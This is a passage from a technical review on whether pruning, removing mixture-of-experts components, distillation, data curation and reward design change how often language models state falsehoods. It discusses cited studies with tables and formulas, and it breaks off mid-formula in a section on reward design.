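*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) tested recall and reading in the same pruned models. It used SparseGPT to prune two OPT and two LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters. Some tasks gave the model only a question. Others added a passage containing the answer, and in one of these the passage contradicted a well-known fact and the model had to answer from the passage. The paper also tested whether the models could learn a simple rule from examples in the prompt. The table shows how many weights SparseGPT could remove before average accuracy dropped by more than 5% of its original value.

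| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | Passage or memory | 50% |
| Natural Questions with a passage | Passage or memory | 60% |
| Linear classification | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Passage that contradicts a known fact | Passage | 70% |

These results help explain the more faithful summaries. At 50% sparsity, a model has lost some factual recall but can still read a document, so the improvement need not come from a better-organised memory. The models tolerated the most pruning in the task where memory was a hindrance.

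For factuality errors, the result is evidence against the claim about surplus parameters. These were base models, which aren't trained to abstain, so most of the correct answers lost to pruning probably became wrong ones. The thresholds are consistent with a small improvement in recall below 30% sparsity, but not at 64%, where Hoffman and McGlashan's small network did best.

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the full models with smaller ones that developers had trained separately. Cutting the number of parameters by more than 30% significantly reduced recall, but even with 60% to 70% fewer parameters, models could still largely use information in the prompt. The loss of recall therefore isn't caused only by the disruption of deleting weights after training.

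Von Rad and colleagues seem to disagree, since they report that compression largely preserves factual knowledge and harms reasoning more. After Wanda removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept 84% of its score on their knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests. But the knowledge tests are multiple-choice, and the retention scores include lucky guesses. On MMLU, which has four options per question, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin over guessing fell from about 36 points to 16, a loss of more than half. With the 2:4 pattern, MMLU accuracy was 27.6%, barely better than guessing, yet the model's overall knowledge retention was still 61%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost much less accuracy on MMLU with unstructured pruning, falling from 71.8% to 67.0%.

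Their truthfulness results are closer to those of Jin and colleagues. In one group of tests, models answer from memory, and in another they check claims about science and health against evidence. A third group combines TruthfulQA with tests of whether a model can recognise a hallucination. Higher scores are better, and all the pruned models in the table have 50% unstructured sparsity.

| Model | Answers from memory | Claims with evidence | Recognising hallucinations and TruthfulQA |
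|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 51.8 | 66.8 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 34.3 | 66.6 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 41.3 | 70.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 58.0 | 63.7 | 45.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda | 49.0 | 66.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 52.3 | 66.3 | 47.0 |

Every pruned model got worse at answering from memory, but none got much worse when evidence was available. The small gains in the last column are weak evidence of improvement, because most of the tests behind it require a yes-or-no judgement and the models score close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each memory test had only 100 questions, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

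### Right answers that drop in rank

A pruned model that gives a wrong answer may still hold the right one. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions before and after the pruning method Wanda removed half its weights. Both times, each question was asked in open form and with four answer options. The study used nine languages because the same pruning harmed some far more than others. Accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

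They then looked at questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. For 12% of the English questions and 39% of the Swahili ones, the pruned model could no longer produce the answer but still picked it from the options. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among all possible next tokens. Across the languages, the share of questions the model got right on its first choice fell from 46.9% to 37.8% after pruning. The share it got right at least once in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

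If the view about loose associations is right, pruning should weaken competing wrong answers more than the right one. Here the right answers fell in rank. Some were bound to fall because the questions were chosen from those the original model got right, but overall accuracy fell too, so gains on other questions did not make up for the losses.

The experiment is a limited test of memory because every prompt included a passage the model could use. Some recorded errors were also not confabulations. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century", which is vaguer but consistent. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5, which suggests that pruning had partly disturbed how the model phrased its answers.

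Wen and colleagues also pruned Qwen3 models of several sizes. Pruning weakened the smaller models' ability to recognise right answers about as much as their ability to produce them, while the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models lost at most 2% on multiple-choice questions. One explanation the researchers offer is that larger models store the same information in several places. If so, large models have surplus parameters that help preserve right answers.

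### Repairing damage in models of different sizes

Extra size does not always give this protection. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Each prompt mentioned two people who went to a shop, one of whom then gave something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. The models rely largely on a small set of heads, units within the attention layers, to find that name in the prompt.

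The team switched off these heads until their direct support for the right name had fallen by 0.5 logits. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The rest of the network made up for the whole loss in the smallest model, but about 0.38 logits of the loss remained in the largest. Small models normally have other heads that lower the right name's score, and these lower it less when the name's direct support weakens. The largest model has little of this suppression to reduce.

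Actual pruning gave a less clear result. Gupta and colleagues removed half of the attention heads. When they chose sets that included many of the important heads, larger models repaired less of the damage. When they chose sets at random, the amount of repair did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

This is compatible with the finding that larger models usually cope better with pruning. Chrysostomou and colleagues found that SparseGPT caused no significant change in the quality of Llama-2 70B's summaries in any of 20 comparisons, but caused significant changes in five for the 7-billion-parameter model. They removed the same share of weights from each model, while Gupta and colleagues compared equal amounts of damage to one ability. A larger model may suffer less damage from ordinary pruning and still repair less of any damage that reaches its reading heads. Gupta and colleagues'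 experiment did not measure false statements, but it suggests that removing the wrong weights could make a large model's summaries less faithful.

### Which internal features survive

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that rare features survive pruning more often than common ones, the opposite of what we would expect if pruning worked by clearing away weak and rarely used associations. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, each active on only some tokens. They trained one autoencoder on the original model and another on the pruned model, and counted a feature as surviving if both had closely matching versions of it.

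The study covered three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. When Wanda removed the same share of weights, the figures were 85% and 35%. Rare features survived more often than frequent ones in nearly every condition. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many other features share, so removing weights is more likely to disturb them.

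A rare feature is not the same as a rare fact, though, because a feature for legal language could be rare in a sample of web text and still help with thousands of facts. How well a feature was preserved also did not predict how important it was. Switching off one of the best-preserved features changed the model's output about as much as switching off one of the worst-preserved, with a difference of at most 1.2%.

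A simpler explanation for the pattern may be that the autoencoders for the original and pruned models started from the same random values. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different starting values shared fewer than 4% of their features, whereas those for the original and lightly pruned models shared 50% to 80%. The comparisons between original and pruned models used the first random seed as their reference. If both autoencoders had the same starting values, much of the match could come from that. Training adjusts rare features less often, so they would stay closest to their starting values and appear to survive pruning best. Repeating the comparison with different starting values would show whether this is the cause. For now, the result does not support the idea that pruning removes rare associations, and it is only weak evidence that pruning preserves them.

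### Removing whole experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a developer can remove entire subnetworks, called experts. A router sends each token to only a few experts, but all of them must stay in memory, so removing the least useful ones saves a lot of space. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) did this to four models with 20 to 35 billion parameters and 32 to 256 experts per layer.

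They ran 128 biomedical examples through each model to decide which experts to keep, and compared six ways of scoring the experts. EASY-EP, one of the better methods, scores an expert highly if the router weights it heavily, its output is large, and the layer substantially changes the model's representation of the token. Three language models then judged whether each summary contained anything its source did not support.

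On biomedical text, most methods could remove about half of the experts without a clear rise in hallucination, at least in the two Qwen models. GPT-OSS, which has only 32 experts per layer, got worse at lower levels of removal. When it summarised research papers, its rate of hallucinated summaries rose from 10.5% with 37.5% of experts removed to 17.3% with half removed. On the same task, Nemotron 3 Nano's rate rose from 20.1% with all its experts to 44.7% with half removed.

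It took less pruning to make the models less reliable on general news articles. GPT-OSS hallucinated in 1.3% of its news summaries before pruning and in 11.1% after losing 37.5% of its experts. The rate for Qwen3.6, which has 256 experts per layer, rose from 2.7% to 12.2%, but only after it lost 62.5% of them.

Removing half of a model's experts generally left confabulation rates in biomedical summaries near their original level. If those experts were surplus for biomedical text, and surplus parameters cause confabulation, the summaries should have become more faithful than the original model's. The test is limited, though, because experts that the router seldom selects have little opportunity to interfere with an answer.

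Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the news results arose because choosing experts with biomedical text had removed those that the models needed for news. They added general text to the sample used for Qwen3.6. With half the experts removed, the score on general tasks rose from 0.689 to 0.915, but hallucination in news summaries did not fall. It was 3.1% with the biomedical sample and 6.0% with the mixed one, a difference within the variation between runs. A better choice of experts can evidently restore a model's general skills without making it more faithful.

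The team also tested the models on medical questions. With careful pruning, models that had lost 75% of their experts were often still as good as before at spotting nonsensical questions or noticing that no option was correct. They lost accuracy after less pruning on a test that suggests an answer, which may be wrong, and checks whether the model accepts it. All of these tests are multiple choice, so they do not measure how often the models would state a falsehood in their own words.

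### Shorter summaries and pairwise judgments

Two ways of measuring hallucination gave opposite results at high levels of expert pruning. In the absolute test, judges read one summary and decide whether it contains a hallucination. In the relative test, they decide whether the pruned model's summary or the original model's contains more unsupported material. A relative rate of 0.5 means neither model is worse.

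When Yamaguchi and colleagues increased the share of experts removed from Qwen3.6 from 50% to 75%, the absolute hallucination rate on research papers rose from 11.9% to 17.9%. The relative rate fell from 0.507 to 0.204, which made the pruned model seem much more faithful than the original. The researchers call the cause "summary collapse". The average summary shrank from 205 words in the original model to 97 in the pruned one, and the judges found that the pruned model left out more crucial information.

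The shorter summary has an advantage in a comparison. Suppose the original model makes twenty claims, two of them unsupported, and the pruned model makes eight, one of them unsupported. The pruned model's summary contains fewer hallucinations, although a larger share of it is wrong. Length may matter even more when neither summary has a clear error, because a judge that has to choose may pick the longer one as having more hallucinations. Many of the relative judgments must have concerned summaries with no obvious hallucination, since about 82% of Qwen3.6's summaries passed the absolute test at 75% pruning.

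Standard measures of summary quality did not reveal the problem. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a summary with that of a reference, fell only from 0.846 to 0.833 when the share of weights removed from Qwen3.6 rose from 50% to 75%. On news articles, most pruned models began to repeat themselves and wrote longer summaries that were no more faithful.

Summary collapse could explain part of the human evaluation result from the earlier study. Chrysostomou and colleagues used the same kind of pairwise question, and the pruned Llama-2 7B omitted more information than the unpruned model in 18 cases and less in 5. If its summaries made fewer claims, that alone would explain some of its advantage on hallucinations. Comparing the number of unsupported claims with the total number of claims in each summary would show how much of the advantage comes from making fewer claims.

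This problem affects the automatic scores less. SummaC and HaRiM+ average over sentences or words, so cutting a summary in half does not improve its score unless the remaining half is better supported. The earlier study also stopped at 50% sparsity, while the clearest collapse came at 75%. However, removing half the weights of a dense model is not equivalent to removing half the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The 284 significant results therefore probably reflect a real increase in agreement with the source, which could come from more copying and more cautious content.

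Small differences between summaries are hard to judge. Yamaguchi and colleagues asked three people to check 30 of the summaries. People and language models mostly agreed at high levels of pruning, but at moderate levels they agreed about which of two summaries was better no more often than expected by chance.

### Models that are sparse from the start

Pruning a model after training only indirectly tests whether surplus connections cause confabulation. The original model spread its facts over all of its weights, so deleting half of the weights can damage its recall even if the facts were well organised. A network that is sparse during training has to organise its facts within the connections it has. No published experiment appears to have compared how often such a network and an equivalent dense one confabulate.

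Sparsity might reduce confabulation by allowing more dimensions with the same number of weights. In the simple associative memory, interference falls as the number of dimensions grows. A dense 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million non-zero entries, and so does a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix in which 99% of the entries are zero. The sparse matrix could keep similar facts further apart, but it would not necessarily hold more of them, since the number of adjustable weights still limits how much information it can store.

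In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of their weights to zero. The parts of these networks responsible for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text, were much smaller and easier to understand than in dense networks. This suggests that training with few connections can produce simpler internal organisation. But for a given network size, sparser networks were less capable, and these tasks do not test factual recall.

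In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin reported that image classifiers contain small subnetworks that could match the full network when trained alone from the same starting values. Many connections were therefore unnecessary for the task. However, they had to train and prune the full network to identify which connections to keep. A classifier that sorts pictures into ten categories also has far fewer isolated facts to store than a language model.

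Mixture-of-experts models are the only widely used language models that are sparse throughout training. All their weights can be non-zero, but the model uses only some of them for each token. In Li's comparison, these models' factual accuracy tracked their total parameters more closely than their active parameters, so a model can recall facts well while using few of its parameters at a time.

A direct test would train three networks on the same text: a dense one, a sparse one of the same width, and a wider sparse one with as many non-zero weights as the dense network. If surplus connections cause confabulation, the sparse network of the same width should make fewer false statements than the dense one. If only the wider network improves, that would suggest that separating similar facts helps and that reducing the number of weights does not.

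## Do distillation and data curation reduce confabulation?

Distillation and data curation change what a network learns from, whereas pruning changes a network that has already learned, so they can leave the network's size unchanged. If surplus parameters cause confabulation, students smaller than their teachers should make fewer false statements. If networks have too little room for rare facts, leaving some facts out of the training text should help a network store the others. On OpenAI's account, confabulation depends in large part on whether the training examples teach a model to answer when it does not know.

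### Hard and soft labels

A language model normally learns from hard labels, which treat the word that came next in the training text as right and every other word as wrong. If the text is "The student did well in physics", the penalty for the last word is −log s(physics), where s(w) is the probability that the model gives to word w. In distillation, a student can learn from soft labels instead, which are the teacher's probabilities t(w) for every possible next word. The penalty is then:

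L_soft = −Σ t(w) log s(w), summed over every word w

This is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, add the two penalties, with a weight α on the soft labels:

L = L_hard + α L_soft

Suppose the teacher gives "physics" a probability of 0.4, "maths" 0.3, "assignments" 0.2 and "arts" 0.1. With hard labels alone, the penalty is lowest when the student gives "physics" a probability of 1. The combined penalty is lowest when that probability is 0.70 if α is 1, and 0.45 if α is 10.

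Nguyen and colleagues argue that hard labels contribute to hallucination by making models overconfident, but hard labels need not have this effect when there is enough training text. If "physics" follows a particular sentence opening 40% of the time, the average hard-label penalty over many such sentences is lowest when the model gives "physics" a probability of 0.4. This is why OpenAI expects pretraining to produce calibrated models. Nguyen and colleagues' argument is stronger for fine-tuning, where a model is trained on few examples and may go through each one several times.

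### Students of the same size

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, with and without soft labels from a larger model of the same family. The students then summarised news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and from XSUM, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Vectara's Hughes model scored how consistent each summary was with its article. The factual rate, a second measure, estimates how much of the summary comes from the article, based on the student's attention to it. The table gives average scores without soft labels, then with the largest reported weight on soft labels.

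| Student and teacher | Consistency, XSUM | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSUM | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, from 13B | 73.8% → 76.2% | 86.3% → 87.7% | 91.2% → 89.7% | 94.8% → 93.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, from 70B | 79.2% → 80.9% | 93.5% → 93.8% | 59.1% → 59.6% | 80.7% → 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, from 32B | 76.0% → 77.6% | 92.3% → 92.5% | 71.6% → 73.6% | 89.5% → 90.2% |

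Soft labels raised consistency on XSUM by 1.6 to 2.4 points. Scores also varied across runs with different learning rates and batch sizes, with a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points for XSUM consistency. On CNN/Daily Mail, the gains for the two newer students were smaller than this variation. The factual rate fell in three of the six comparisons, including both for Llama-2, the student whose consistency improved most. Llama-2's results are also the hardest to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues added teacher-written answers to its training examples, so the soft labels were not the only difference.

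Each student model had the same number of parameters whether or not it was trained on soft labels. The study therefore tests the effect of the training targets rather than network size, and it measures only faithfulness to a document. It modestly supports the idea that the training objective affects confabulation, but provides little evidence about the role of surplus parameters or storage.

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, found that a mixture of hard and soft labels beat soft labels alone on reasoning and coding tests. Students trained on the mixture matched their teachers less closely on teacher-written text, but lost less accuracy when they continued from their own words. They suggest that some places in a text allow many words, while others, called bridges, require an exact one. At a bridge, soft labels can leave some probability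 on wrong tokens, and a single wrong token there can spoil the rest of the text.

The year in a birth date is presumably a bridge. If a student assigns a total probability of 5% to wrong years and the software samples from that distribution, about one answer in twenty will contain a wrong year, and later sentences may build on the error. The study did not measure hallucination, so its findings may not carry over to facts.

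### Smaller students

Von Rad and colleagues tested students that were smaller than their teachers. Nvidia made two Minitron models by removing about half of Llama-3.1-8B and then training what remained on the original model's outputs. It removed whole layers to make one model and narrowed each layer to make the other. Low-Rank Clone, a method that shrinks and distils a model in one process, reduced Qwen-2.5-7B by 43%. The table compares these students with a model that SparseGPT pruned without distillation. The last two columns give scores as a percentage of the original model's.

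| Model | MMLU accuracy | Original's MMLU accuracy | Truthfulness retained | Instruction following retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, fewer layers | 60.9% | 61.4% | 71% | 49% |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 58.0% | 61.4% | 54% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, half its weights pruned | 48.3% | 61.4% | 92% | 88% |
| Low-Rank Clone | 64.5% | 71.8% | 96% | 91% |

None of these students became more truthful, despite having about half the parameters and a good teacher. They should have if surplus parameters caused confabulation. The Minitron models nearly matched the original on MMLU but lost much more truthfulness than the pruned model, which did far worse on MMLU.

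However, the truthfulness score is an imprecise measure of confabulation, because von Rad and colleagues combine tests of misinformation and hallucination with a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The Minitron models also lost more than half of their ability to follow instructions, which could lower their truthfulness scores even if their stored facts were intact. Low-Rank Clone's better result may be partly due to the original model, since Qwen kept more of its truthfulness than Llama under every compression method that the study applied to both.

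Developers now often use distillation to teach reasoning, by fine-tuning a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. In 2025, DeepSeek did this with several open models, using reasoning from its own R1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of distillation alone tended to increase hallucination on factual questions. Models that went through both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less.

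In Kirichenko and colleagues' study, the two reasoning models that abstained less often had also been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. They were the same size as the models they were compared with, so capacity cannot explain the difference. One possible cause is that the reasoning they copied nearly always ended in an answer.

### Answers that a student has no way of knowing

Suppose a teacher model has stored the birthplace of an obscure botanist and its student has not. The training example gives the question and the right town. The student can reduce its penalty by storing the town, but it can also learn to answer birthplace questions with the name of a town, even when it has not stored the right one. Soft labels do not solve this problem, because a teacher that has stored the answer gives it nearly all of the probability, and the student is trained to match that confidence without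 having stored the fact.

Some evidence suggests that models learn this habit. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 analysis in which fine-tuned models, when asked questions they could not answer, imitated the answers that the fine-tuning data had given to other unfamiliar questions. If those answers were confident names and dates, the model would respond with confident names and dates too.

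In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early test of a related danger, that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes a model worse at recalling familiar ones. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time recording its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

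The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, they did a lot. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in a formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the fraction of training examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer during fine-tuning, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the training facts are known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should get 40.6% of the test questions right, falling to 36.4% once it has also learned the unknown half. In the most extreme case, after 50 passes over unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 56% of the questions that it had reliably answered before fine-tuning.

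Removing the unknown facts prevented most of this damage. Training only on facts that the model already answered most reliably gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for facts on which its most likely answer was correct only some of the time. A developer who filters by familiarity should therefore keep facts that the model sometimes gets right.

Kaplan and colleagues later repeated the experiment with newer open models and tried distillation as a remedy. When Qwen2.5-1.5B learned equal numbers of known and unknown facts, its accuracy on other familiar facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. It did not fall when the training set contained only known facts. The researchers then saved a copy of the model after one pass over the known facts and used it as a teacher for the rest of the training, a method called self-distillation. They added this penalty to the usual one, averaged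 over tokens:

λ × τ² × KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL again measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The method divides both models' raw scores by the temperature τ before converting them to probabilities. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5. This value of τ sharpens the probabilities, so two options with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, become 0.94 and 0.06.

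Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on familiar facts to about 2 points, and the student learned nearly as many new facts, with a gap of less than 1.5 points. Penalties that kept the weights near their old values were much less effective, leaving accuracy on familiar facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

The internal measurements suggest that self-distillation works by limiting interference. The model's representations of familiar places shifted by about 11% during ordinary training on invented names that resembled real ones. With self-distillation they shifted by about 5%, the same as when the invented names were random codes.

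The method also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 of its examples lowered the model's factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, while self-distillation lowered it by 1.7. Training only the attention layers reduced the drop to 0.9 points because the model learned almost no new facts, but its answers to general instructions were slightly worse.

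Of the distillation results, these are the clearest evidence of improved factual recall. They support the claim that overlapping facts corrupt one another, but not the claim about surplus parameters, because the student and teacher were the same size. The method prevents errors that fine-tuning creates, so a model that never learned the botanist's birthplace would gain nothing from staying close to an earlier copy of itself.

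### Fewer facts, more repetition and cleaner text

Curated training text usually contains fewer facts, repeats each one more often, and includes less useless or false material. Experiments by Hron and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu and Li show that all three changes can matter.

*How do language models learn facts?* found that the best amount of repetition also changes during training, in experiments on small transformers trained on invented biographies. The models first learned which answers were common overall, such as which cities people tended to come from. Their recall of facts about individuals then stayed near zero for a long time, while the attention layers learned to connect a person's name with the detail the text called for. The models began to store facts about particular people only after this plateau.

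The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, because frequent repetition helped the attention layers develop. After the plateau, uneven data became a disadvantage, since the models were slow to learn about the people who appeared least. Training on a small group of people first and then on everyone equally gave the best results. Repeating a few facts early in training can therefore help a model learn many others later.

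The models still guessed when they learned more efficiently. As soon as they began to recall people from the training data, they also gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in it, though less confidently than for people who were. This fits OpenAI's view that pretraining teaches a model to produce plausible answers even when it cannot determine the right one. The difference in confidence is encouraging because a model could use it to decide when to abstain.

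### Leaving facts out

*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026), a paper from Apple, reports the most direct test of removing facts from training data. It found that a model recalls fewer facts than its capacity allows whenever the facts in its training data contain more information than it can store. The shortfall is greater when a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely.

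A calculation shows how too many facts could have this effect. Suppose a model can store 16 million bits, and its training text contains two million birth dates of 16 bits each. It could store half of the dates exactly and get about a million right. Or it could store 8 bits about every date, leaving 256 equally likely possibilities for each, and get only about 7,800 right. The usual training penalty averages 8 bits per date in both cases, so training does not favor storing exact dates. If the developer removes a million dates, the model has room to store the rest exactly.

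A real model would probably fall between these extremes. The number of possible answers also matters. Spreading the memory over all the facts worked better in the example from *The Cost of Compression*, where each question had only ten possible answers. When a question has tens of thousands, partial information is rarely enough to identify the right one.

Uneven frequency wastes training as well as storage. If the training data mentions a fact 100,000 times, the model probably learns little from the last 90,000 mentions. Those 90,000 mentions could instead raise 1,000 other facts from 10 mentions each to 100, which might be enough for the model to learn many of them.

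Ye and colleagues select data using only the training loss, the model's penalty on each piece of text, so they don't need to know in advance which facts are common or how many the model can hold. If the loss on a fact stays high, the model is not learning it, so leaving it out does little harm. A fact with a very low loss needs less repetition. The plain-language summary of *Cram Less to Fit More* describes the method as skipping facts that the model cannot learn and putting more emphasis on rarer ones that it can.

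On partly synthetic data, the data selection method raised accuracy to the capacity limit. The researchers also trained GPT2-Small (110 million parameters) from scratch on Wikipedia text with annotated facts. With the selection method, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as with ordinary training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full text.

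That comparison suggests that storage did not limit the larger model's recall. It had more than ten times as many parameters as the small model, so it should have had room for about ten times as many facts, but it recalled only about 1.3 times as many after training on the same text. Many facts may have appeared too rarely for the larger model to learn them in the training time available.

The study is still good evidence that small models have too little room for rare facts, because the small model recalled more when its training text contained fewer facts. It also fits part of the view about loose associations, since removing unlearnable facts may leave fewer half-learned ones to interfere with the rest. But the improvement came from removing facts while the number of parameters stayed the same.

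The method removes some facts and repeats some of the others more often, so the result does not show how much each change contributed. An experiment could train one model on the reduced text for the same number of passes as the original, and another for the same total number of tokens. Any gain in the first model would come from fewer facts, and any additional gain in the second would come from repetition.

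Better recall may reduce false statements only slightly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of a set of questions and guesses wrongly on the rest. If it learns 1.3 times as many facts, it gets 26% right, and its error rate falls only from 80% to 74%. To make far fewer errors, the model would also have to abstain when asked about facts that the developer left out of the training data, and the selection method doesn't train it to do that.

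The mixture of facts and other text can also have less predictable effects. Xu and colleagues describe research in which random facts competed with more structured text for storage in the model. Changing the proportions changed how much each bit of storage reduced the loss, so the best use of storage could shift abruptly from one source to the other. Adding a little more textbook material might therefore cause a small model to stop learning a whole class of facts.

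### Textbook-like synthetic text

Microsoft trained its small phi models on heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text that resembles textbooks. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the result of a football match as an example of information to leave out of the training data, so that a small model has more capacity for reasoning. The report also acknowledges that the smallest phi-3 model did poorly on TriviaQA because it could not store many facts.

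In the next generation, the gap between skills and factual knowledge was large. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, was trained on a large amount of synthetic text. According to Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), it scored 56% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 51% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it scored only 3, compared with 39 for GPT-4o.

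Clean explanations evidently helped phi-4 to reason but did not teach it obscure names and dates. The view that a model has limited room to store what it learns predicts this result. However, phi-4 is probably also much smaller than GPT-4o, and there is no matched model trained on ordinary text to show what the synthetic text contributed. Phi-4's low SimpleQA score does not by itself mean that it confabulated often, because Microsoft had trained it to decline questions beyond its knowledge, and it abstained on many of the questions it did not get right.

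Synthetic text can also pass on a teacher model's mistakes. If the teacher generates a false birthplace and repeats it in many training passages, the student is more likely to learn it, because repetition makes statements easier to store whether they are true or false. Text with no spelling mistakes, advertisements or duplicated pages can still contain false statements.

### Training on what a model already believes

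The most accurate training text does not always produce the most accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared fine-tuning on Wikipedia text with fine-tuning on text the models wrote themselves, which contained more errors. The study used three models with about 7 billion parameters each and covered biographies, book and film plots, and medical terms.

The researchers split the models' own text into short claims and filtered them. One filter kept claims that the matching Wikipedia article supported. Another used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to keep claims that the model appeared to represent as true. As a control, a third version kept claims at random. The researchers kept about the same number of claims in each training set, because shorter answers tend to contain a smaller share of errors. If no claims in a passage remained,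 they replaced it with a refusal. The table shows the share of claims in new biographies that Wikipedia supported.

| Fine-tuning text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Model's own text, claims supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own text, claims the model believes | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

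Filtering by belief worked best for all three models, even though it left more false claims in the training text than filtering by Wikipedia did. For plots, training on Wikipedia text lowered the share of supported claims, from 47.4% to 25.8% in Llama-2 and from 28.7% to 21.4% in Gemma. The likely reason, suggested by Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, is that Wikipedia contains many true facts that a model does not know, and training on them may teach it to make claims beyond its knowledge.

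Other results support this explanation. Filtering Wikipedia text by belief improved the models in every case but one, where the probe rejected every claim. The advantage of filtering by belief over filtering by Wikipedia also tended to be largest for subjects that appeared least often in a large sample of web text.

Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Random filtering produced about half of Mistral's total gain. Before fine-tuning, Mistral's biographies contained an average of 63 claims, of which about 19 were supported. After training on claims it believed, they contained 10 to 11, of which about 8 were supported, and it declined 29% of requests. Readers would see far fewer falsehoods but would also learn less. The claims that only the belief filter kept tended to be less detailed, so the models may also have learned to make vaguer statements, which are more likely to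 be true.

The improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data. After a Mistral model was trained on its own plot summaries, filtered by belief, the share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 30% to 69%, though it declined 45% of requests. The plot summaries are unlikely to have taught it much about the people in the biographies, so the training must mostly have changed which claims it makes. This supports OpenAI's view that training can discourage guessing without adding knowledge or changing the network's size.

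## Does changing the reward change confabulation?

If OpenAI's account is right, a model should guess less once its developer stops rewarding guesses. The most direct test is to train the same starting model on the same questions and change only the score for each kind of answer. Several teams have run such tests since 2025, mostly on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They found that the reward strongly affects how often these models make false statements but has little effect on how many facts they store.

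### Three kinds of reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each training question and a grader scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above that question's average more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two ways of scoring:

- The binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.
- The ternary reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

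If a model gives one wrong answer and one abstention, both score −1 under the binary reward, so training favours neither. One lucky guess would then push the model towards guessing. Under the ternary reward, the abstention scores 0, above the average of −0.5, so training favours it. As with the AA-Omniscience index, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

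A third design asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use this formula, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = c − (q − c)²

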